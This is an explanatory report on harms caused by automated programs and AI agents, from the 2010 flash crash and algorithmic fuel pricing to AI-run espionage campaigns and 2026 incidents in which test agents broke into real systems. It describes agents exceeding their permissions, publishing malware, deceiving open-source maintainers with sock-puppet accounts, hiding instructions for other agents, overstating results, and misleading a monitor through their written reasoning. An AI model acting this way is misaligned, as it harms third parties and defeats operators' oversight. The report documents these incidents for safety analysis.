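The official account of the second case describes no deception of this kind. On 6 May 2010 American share prices were already falling because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which officials identified to the New York Times as Waddell & Reed Financial, began selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so an investor who owns shares can sell E-minis to protect against a further fall.

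Wanting that protection was legitimate. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the joint report by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), attributes much of the trouble to how the company sold. The company used a program set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the whole market in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. The program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

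A rule based on trading volume is reasonable as long as heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it often didn't. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Meanwhile they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, and each resale added to the volume on which the fund's program based its next orders.

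If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program tries to sell 900 in the next. If trading firms then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 20,000 a minute, the program tries to sell 1,800, even though nobody has become more willing to own them. The extra sales push the price down, other firms sell in response, and the volume rises again.

The price of the E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. Then, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, it fell a further 1.7% while high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Outstanding offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. Arbitrageurs, who profit when equivalent assets have different prices, had also spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap contracts and selling the matching shares.

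At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Buyers returned, some of the pressure to sell eased, and the price soon began to recover. The pause ended the fall but did not stop the fund's program, which had helped to start it. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then, and it kept selling until about 2:51 as the market rose.

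The worst disruption to many individual shares came later, and this time safety measures were part of the cause. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had built pauses into their trading systems so that staff could check what was happening after a sharp move. The fall in the index set off many of these pauses at about the same time. Some firms resumed trading with worse prices or smaller offers, and a significant number left the market. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that firms post only because the rules require them to quote a price. Some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000.

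Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and the main indices closed about 3% down on the day. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel them. Each firm's decision to pause trading was prudent, but a single fall triggered so many pauses that buyers disappeared when sellers needed them. This was a correlated failure among safeguards, and it did not require the firms to run copies of the same program.

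Not everyone accepts the regulators' emphasis on one large sale. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". The regulators' own figures support this. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the long-term investors who were selling made net sales of more than 80,000 contracts, and the fund accounted for less than half of them. *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* asks why high-frequency firms that were supposedly desperate to get rid of contracts bought 200 more at the height of the panic. It also objects that the regulators relied too heavily on interviews with the firms involved to explain why individual shares collapsed a few minutes after the index had begun to recover.

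There may also have been some misuse. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from London, with "spoofing" the E-mini market, and alleged that his orders had contributed to the crash. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about where prices are heading. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. But he had spoofed the market on many other days without a crash, so this was probably one contributing cause at most. The loop between the fund's program and the high-frequency firms and the simultaneous withdrawal of buyers could both have occurred without a spoofer.

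### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The crash was over in minutes and everyone could see it. Programs can also affect one another in ways that are much harder to notice. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) documents this at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Under Germany's price-disclosure rules, a program can follow every price change a rival makes, and the researchers used the same data to study the results.

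Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe the software and the final results in an article with the same main title. Suppliers reveal little about how their programs work, but they say in their marketing materials that the software learns from past prices, sales and costs. It sets a price, measures the resulting sales and adjusts the price. Many such programs use reinforcement learning, a method that makes a program more likely to repeat choices that have worked well. Suppliers also say that most customers let the software set prices without human intervention.

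No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. They looked at how often each station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four measures had their sharpest break within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met the test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

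Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when its owner expects a good year, and its profits would then rise anyway. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each station would. A brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology, and this help should have little to do with local conditions. The method fails if brands that encouraged adoption also did something else at the same time that raised margins.

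On this basis, adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its selling price and its costs, by roughly 15% on average. But stations with no local competitor gained nothing from the software. In markets with two or three stations, margins did not rise if only some of the stations adopted it. Where all of them did, margins were almost 40% higher than in similar markets where none had. A 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues had put the rise at 28% for markets with two stations, again with no change if only one adopted, so the pattern is more certain than the exact figure. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 40% rise adds only about 3 cents to the price drivers pay.

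Margins rose only where every local rival had the software, which suggests that it weakened competition. Better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. The researchers also found a likely mechanism. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

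A small example shows why fast matching keeps prices up. Two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, so each earns €10 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and attracts half of the other's customers, it sells 150 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents and earns €12. Once the rival matches the cut, both sell 100 litres again and earn €8. If the rival takes a day to match, the first station earns an extra €48 in that time. If the rival takes five minutes, the first station earns an extra 17 cents and then €2 an hour less than it did at the start, so a program that learns from its profits will soon stop cutting prices.

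Economists use the term tacit coordination for competitors keeping prices high without communicating. The study is good evidence that something of this kind happened, but it cannot show exactly how, because nobody outside the companies has seen the code. Harrington (2024) notes that stations across Germany widely adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If local rivals were using the same program, the coordination may have come from its design or from shared data, rather than from each program learning it separately. Clark and Ershov point out that the data cannot settle this, and they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. Experiments on language-model agents that set prices can reveal more about the mechanism, because the researchers can read what the agents write.

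### What these programs could not do

The crash and the petrol prices show that narrow tools can do harm together without being misused, even when each is working as its owner wanted.

The pricing software stretches the idea of a narrow tool, because it runs all day and partly works out its own strategy. But it could change only the price of petrol. It could not contact a rival's owner, spread a rumour about the station across the road or find another way to make money. The fund's program was even more limited. When buyers became scarce, it could not look for them in another market or offer the contracts privately to a bank. Neither program could recruit others to its task, and both affected other programs only through prices and orders. Neither could resist being switched off, because neither could take its own shutdown into account.

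These limits made the programs easier to guard against. The exchange could not predict when a crash would happen, but it knew that trouble would appear as abnormal price movements, so it could build a safeguard against them. An agent with a web browser and a command line can cause trouble in many more places, and its operators would have to watch all of them.

| | Arup fraud | Flash crash | Petrol pricing |
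|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The fraudsters | Each firm set its own; no firm is known to have wanted a crash | Station owners and brands, who wanted higher profits |
| Who chose the steps? | The fraudsters | People chose the trading rules; programs chose the individual orders | The software, within the task of setting a price |
| Who arranged the cooperation? | The fraudsters | Nobody; the programs reacted to one another's trades | Possibly nobody, though a shared supplier may have played a part |
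| Who could stop it, and how soon? | The fraudsters at any time, or the employee by checking; the transfers went on for a week | The exchange, whose automatic pause came 13 minutes after the sale began | Any owner, within minutes; researchers reported the effect about three years after the software spread |

The petrol pricing software was the easiest of the three to switch off, but its effects probably lasted the longest. Station owners saw only good profits, and drivers could not know what they would have paid without the software.

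## A hacking group directs a team of AI agents

In 2025 a group of hackers used a team of AI agents to spy on companies and governments. Unlike the trading and pricing programs, these agents could take on new kinds of work and recruit help. People chose the victims but let the agents decide most of their own steps.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its language model, Claude, to break into organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. They targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins.

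The hackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to mostly free, open-source security-testing tools. A lead copy of Claude split each attack into small technical jobs, and other copies carried them out. Each job looked legitimate by itself, which disguised the purpose of the attack.

People chose the targets and stepped in at a few fixed points after that. Once Claude had mapped a target's systems and found a weakness, a person decided whether to exploit it. A person also approved the use of stolen passwords to move further into the network, and decided at the end which data to take. Between these points the agents worked on their own, against several organisations at once, and kept records so that an interrupted campaign could resume.

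Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, preparing the attack and exploring the network behind it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. In another, Claude worked through a victim's database for two to six hours, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If a four-hour job takes ten minutes of a person's time, one person could in principle supervise 24 such jobs at once.

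Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check them carefully. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about how autonomous it was

Some security researchers soon called this account "made up", and others thought Anthropic had overstated the incident, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as network addresses) that help other defenders look for the same attacker. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who complained about this and summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value".

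Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Claims "90% Autonomous" AI Hacking Campaign* mentions another doubt, about why hackers would get so much more out of AI than other users do. Part of the answer may be that hackers can tolerate more failure. A spy who tries 30 organisations and gets into a handful has done well, but few businesses would keep paying for software that succeeded so rarely.

The doubts about autonomy are harder to dismiss. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* both covered them. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of activity. This shows how much Claude did, but one decision about which ministry to target may matter more to an attack than a thousand network scans. Anthropic could also see only what happened in Claude, so its records would miss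 any time the hackers spent planning the campaign elsewhere or testing stolen passwords by hand.

Anthropic later published more detail in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity and gave each user a risk score out of 100. GTG-1002 scored 100. It used 30 attack techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users had each used about as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to the way the hackers had Claude link the techniques together, for example by adjusting its approach when it met unexpected systems. But they also found that a person had directed the final transfer of data to the attackers' machine.

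This evidence also comes from Anthropic, so it isn't an independent check. But both of the company's accounts describe agents that did most of the work with little supervision, while people kept a few important decisions. That is more believable than Anthropic's claim, when it announced the case, that the attack happened "without substantial human intervention".

### Why an organised team of agents can still be misuse

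Even if Claude did 90% of the work, this was misuse, because people wanted the espionage, picked the targets and built the software that connected the agents. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the agents adopted a goal of their own or kept going when the hackers wanted them to stop.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so for a time the hackers, rather than the developer, controlled what the model was doing, much like the driver who steals the truck in Chin and colleagues' example.

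A group of agents can therefore be well organised and largely autonomous without being out of control. Who organised the agents matters more. GTG-1002's agents worked within a structure that people had designed, whereas the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 organised themselves.

### Speed, scale and skill

The agents did let the same number of hackers do more. At its peak, GTG-1002's system made several requests a second, far more than a person could type. In 2026, criminals broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a group of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions, as SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* explains. These agents fixed technical problems without an operator. They compromised thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous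 AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

Agents also let attackers handle more victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The same affiliate also took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies' accounts, in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

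A Russian espionage operation, which Anthropic linked to the group known as Midnight Blizzard, used AI agents to help its malicious software avoid detection. Security companies normally slow attackers by learning to recognise their software, which the attackers then have to rewrite by hand. In this operation, agents checked whether security products recognised the software and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

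The evidence on skill is more mixed. GTG-1002 was professional and well funded, so its campaign could not show that amateurs would manage something similar. Two of the 2026 cases come closer:

- One French-speaking activist used a group of agents against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist broke into at least four websites and took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions.
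- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. Its lead agents divided up the work among many others, in what the group called "agent swarms". Other agents searched for unknown flaws in security products and kept working while their owners were away.

Some of these people may already have had relevant skills. One of the students had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The cases suggest that an attack now needs fewer skilled people, but they are weaker evidence that it needs none. Free software may reduce the number further, since anyone can download programs that provide much of the structure GTG-1002 had to build.

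### Attacks that run without human approval

In the operations Anthropic described, people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. In November 2026, Google reported an intrusion in which no person took part at any stage. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes the system, which Google's researchers named "exploit_agent". When a software company publishes a security fix, the system compares the old and new code to find the flaw, then writes and launches an attack on it. Stolen data on one of the attackers' servers suggested that French media, entertainment and education websites were targets.

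This is also misuse, because people built the system and set it running. They left instructions for whoever configured it, and the Russian comments in the code are Google's main evidence of who they were. But they had given up the approvals that GTG-1002 kept. Criminals face the same choice as companies that use agents, because approvals catch mistakes but take time. Exploit_agent's makers chose speed, and their system left conspicuous traces for investigators. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) likewise found that attackers' agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces.

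Published reports of attacks by human-directed AI agents have become more common. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, recorded 177 AI-related cyberattacks in 2026, up to 17 November, and classifies 79 of them as cases in which AI carried out attack work itself. The figure was 13 of 80 in 2025 and none of 27 in 2024. In most cases, AI still helps a person, and the database classifies only 25 attacks since 2023 as run by the AI on its own.

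The database counts reports, so some of the rise may reflect greater interest in the subject. It also relies heavily on single sources, with only 57 of its 289 cases reported by two or more independent publishers. Guru and colleagues found a similar trend among accounts Anthropic had banned. In the year to March 2026, the share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

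### OpenAI's warning

In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI warned that attackers would refine groups of offensive agents and use them deliberately. It called this a credible near-term threat and expected such attacks to be more sophisticated than the one its own agents had carried out.

The warning is based on agents' ability to combine their discoveries. Agents can pursue many leads at once and share every result, while a human team can follow fewer leads and needs time to share what it finds. One agent might find a leaked password and another an account with more permissions than it needs. Either problem may look minor on its own, but together they can open a route into a company's systems. OpenAI therefore recommends several independent layers of protection, so that a group of agents has to defeat all of them.

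The Chinese-speaking group had already begun to do what OpenAI predicted, running its swarms in the months before the warning. In October, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) described an even larger team. It is less clear that attackers will want agents that, like OpenAI's, organise themselves. A spy usually wants particular information and has reasons to avoid attention, so agents that set their own priorities could be a liability. The risk is smaller for criminals who will take any data from any victim.

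Coordination makes misuse worse and also makes loss of control possible. Agents that can divide a job, build on one another's discoveries and keep working unattended are useful to a criminal, and the same abilities would make them hard to stop if nobody were directing them. A company that watches only for agents disobeying their users would have missed GTG-1002, whose agents were doing what their users wanted.

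### Who could stop these attacks

Anthropic could act against GTG-1002 because the hackers depended on its model. The company banned their accounts as it found them during a ten-day investigation. But the attack had been going on for some time before Anthropic noticed it, so stopping it took more than ten days in total.

Attackers have since found ways to make this harder. Some use stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model, so their activity appears to come from the legitimate customer. The French-speaking activist's campaign ran for a month on such keys. Others run models themselves, so no AI company can cut them off. Exploit_agent runs some of its models this way, and The Hacker News mentions a suspected Chinese espionage group that apparently installed a model on its victims' cloud systems.

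If police arrested the only operator of such a system, it might keep attacking until someone found the computers running it and switched them off. The case would have begun as ordinary misuse, but the usual remedy of arresting the person responsible would no longer be enough to end it.

| | GTG-1002 | Six-hour credential theft | Exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The hackers, reportedly for the Chinese state | Criminals, apparently for money | Russian-speaking hackers |
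| Who chose the steps? | Claude chose most of them; people approved the most important | The agents, following the criminals' instructions | The agents, without human approval |
| Who arranged the cooperation? | The hackers | The criminals | The hackers |
| Who could stop it, and how soon? | The hackers at any time; Anthropic, over about ten days once it had noticed | The criminals at any time; the theft took less than six hours, leaving defenders little time | The hackers at any time; AI companies could cut off only the models they host |

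## AI agents that entered real systems without being told to

The hackers behind GTG-1002 and exploit_agent wanted to break into other people's computers. In 2026 several AI companies and a British government institute found that agents had also attacked real systems that nobody had asked them to touch. Most of these agents worked alone, so the cases show what autonomous agents can do with little or no coordination.

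### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Before releasing its models, Anthropic tests how well they can hack. In a common test, the capture-the-flag exercise, the model reads a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find hidden information, the "flag". After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for similar behaviour. It found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a later search found a fourth.

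In all four, the instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and the outside company that built the exercises had misunderstood each other, and Claude did have internet access. The instructions also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

In its fuller account from September 2026, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. The model had read that an employee of its fictional target would regularly install a certain software package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, so Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious one. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, and a phone number to get an email address. It tried to pay for the number with other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency,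 then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked.

The package was online for less than an hour. Fifteen real machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database. Nobody had mentioned money in the task, but the agent looked for it, much as Omohundro's argument about subgoals would predict.

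The other three incidents involved different models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag on its fictional target, but came across a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. Four separate runs attacked this company.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched for a replacement and broke into a real company's system, but stopped when it recognised the company's name.
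- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times. It also broke into a stranger's machine and read one person's personal information.

### What the models knew

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. In September it revised this judgement, saying it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It now identifies two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

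Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When it encountered PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", but at the next step it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic later showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement for only about 1% of its actions.

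Researchers also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. Telling the model outright that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package to PyPI, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

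By contrast, when researchers paused Opus 4.7's run and questioned it, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to be there. When they asked who had given permission, it always admitted that its actions were not allowed. Adding a record that showed the company had existed for years barely changed its behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it acted against the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

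Anthropic considers the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment. Each agent kept to its assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign that any agent coordinated with others or tried to hide its actions. However, Mythos 5's answers were not entirely candid. They acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

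### The attack on an open-source project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran 122 tests with seven models. In 10 of the tests, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, all between 25 and 28 July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

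In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found a real project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. According to AISI's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent then proposed a code change that contained malware and presented it as a fix for a crash. It emailed both maintainers under invented names to persuade them to accept the change. It also hid instructions in a bug report, in case another AI agent read and followed them.

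When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then posted a supportive review from a second account, after waiting a few minutes to make the review look independent. Next, it used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification". SC Media reported that the maintainers were not fooled and that one of them closed the request.

Another person tested the malicious code inside an isolated container. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that Mythos 5 briefly gained full control of the container and watched for GitHub credentials, but recovered none. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but warned that in several cases the outcome had depended on people's vigilance.

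This deception went further than anything in Anthropic's four incidents, and nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI is still unsure whether the agent understood that the people were real and, if so, when.

AISI also found signs of contact between separate test runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that one agent's rules for the others included sharing solutions and not using up their common allowance of requests. Nobody had planned this coordination, and it was on a far smaller scale than the message board used earlier that month by about 1,200 OpenAI agents, according to Redwood Research's count.

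### Incidents at other companies and during harmless tasks

CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed intrusions by their own models during tests.

In two other incidents, the assigned work was harmless, so the explanation can't be that people told an agent to hack something and it hacked the wrong thing.

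In June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a health research task broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened public and non-public data, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that, so far, the government did not believe the agent had reached personal information. The agent may also have compromised three other government systems, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026).

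The second incident began with a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model landed on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a false tip. The model claimed to recall someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

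Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October 2026, along with cases in which Claude had exploited flaws in outside servers or found ways to reach data that websites offered only for a fee. The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

### Mistaken belief, overeagerness or a faulty set-up

Some commentators mostly blame the people who set up the tests. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar (2026) treats the Anthropic incidents as failures of containment. Willison found AISI's results "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing filters. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly sealed off.

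A better set-up could also have included an instruction that the agents could end an impossible task without penalty. When researchers replayed the internal research model's run with this instruction added, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target in every replay.

A faulty set-up explains why the agents had the opportunity, but not why some models took it far more often than others. In Anthropic's simulation of its incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates are probably too high because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but it did so with all three models. AISI also found that poor instructions were only part of the explanation. In some runs, its agents wrongly concluded that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits,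 but in others they went beyond the limits despite having everything they needed to solve it.

The mistaken-belief explanation fits the internal research model best. That model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it wasn't, and stopped once it recognised a real company. But when the run was replayed from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the fact that it stopped may have been luck. The explanation doesn't fit Opus 4.7, which knew that the company was real, and it fits Mythos 5 poorly, because better evidence hardly changed what that model did.

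Overeager pursuit of the task explains more of the evidence. Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. In one experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that it could touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder had come three turns earlier. Its own recent activity seemed to make it less likely to follow the instruction.

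Training probably contributed to this. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that companies reward models for appearing to solve problems by any available means. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was rewarded in some exercises for accepting that it was stuck. Employees found the other version more usable, so Anthropic released that one, a decision the company now regards as a mistake. It later trained a version on a wider range of these exercises, which scored an average of 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

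Overeagerness may have partly caused the mistaken beliefs. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero. In the off-switch game, an agent that is certain of its action has no reason to wait for a person's decision. Mythos 5 became more certain that its actions would not affect real systems, although the evidence suggested that they would.

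### What one agent can do by itself

These incidents confirm the first premise of the argument about autonomy, that an agent choosing its own steps can cause harm no person intended. The agents didn't need a secret goal or a group of helpers. But the harm was limited, and there is no sign that any agent tried to keep itself running, while one repeatedly tried to stop.

Copies of a model can also fail in the same way without communicating. In four separate runs, Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for its target.

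A monitor can make the same mistake as the agent it oversees, and reading the agent's explanations can make this more likely. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, which uses Claude Opus 4.8, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

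### Why nobody knows how common this is

The published rates vary widely. Anthropic's first search, which covered many models and kinds of test, found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, on a very difficult challenge with open internet access. Neither figure measures how often an agent doing ordinary office work would behave this way.

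METR tried to assess the problem across the industry in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored these models. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not make it very hard to shut down.

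METR's accompanying list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. None involved an agent taking effective steps to disable its monitors. But in October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

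Readers can't use the list to compare companies or calculate a rate of incidents. Of the 24 cases that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. This may show only that Anthropic publishes more about its models' misbehaviour, since a company that published nothing would have no cases from public documents, however its models behaved. METR also let the companies withdraw silently or remove private information, and it says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or report.

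Victims don't reliably notice these intrusions. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had detected the one affecting it. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first search missed an incident. It later searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe. It has also given METR wide access for an independent investigation, which should make Anthropic's figures more trustworthy but can't show what happened at other companies.

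### Who could have stopped the agents

The operators could have stopped these agents at any time, but they didn't know they needed to. No person ended any of Anthropic's four incidents. The Mythos 5 session timed out, Opus 4.7 lost access when the company's server stopped responding, the Opus 4.6 version used up its allowance of text, and the internal research model stopped by itself. But AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

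| | Mythos 5 and PyPI | Mythos 5 and GitHub | Medicare portal | False murder tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | Anthropic, which wanted the model to find a flag in a fictional company | AISI, which wanted it to solve a security challenge | A person who wanted health research, as far as is known | Anthropic set the general task; the model invented the specific one |
| Who chose the steps? | The agent | The agent | The agent | The agent |
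| Who arranged the cooperation? | Nobody; the agent worked alone | Nobody; some agents left messages and accounts that others used | No cooperation reported | No cooperation reported |
| Who could stop it, and how soon? | Anthropic at any time, but it found the incident only in a later search | AISI, within an hour of the alert but about three days after the first unauthorised action | OpenAI at any time; Australia's government learned of the breach about three months later | Anthropic, before the model sent the form; police learned the source about two months later |

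## How about 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves and attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to write to one another and divided up work without being asked to. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, also without being asked.

Two reports on the case came out on 26 August 2026, one of them by OpenAI. For the other, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings. In late July, Hugging Face had already released a timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length.

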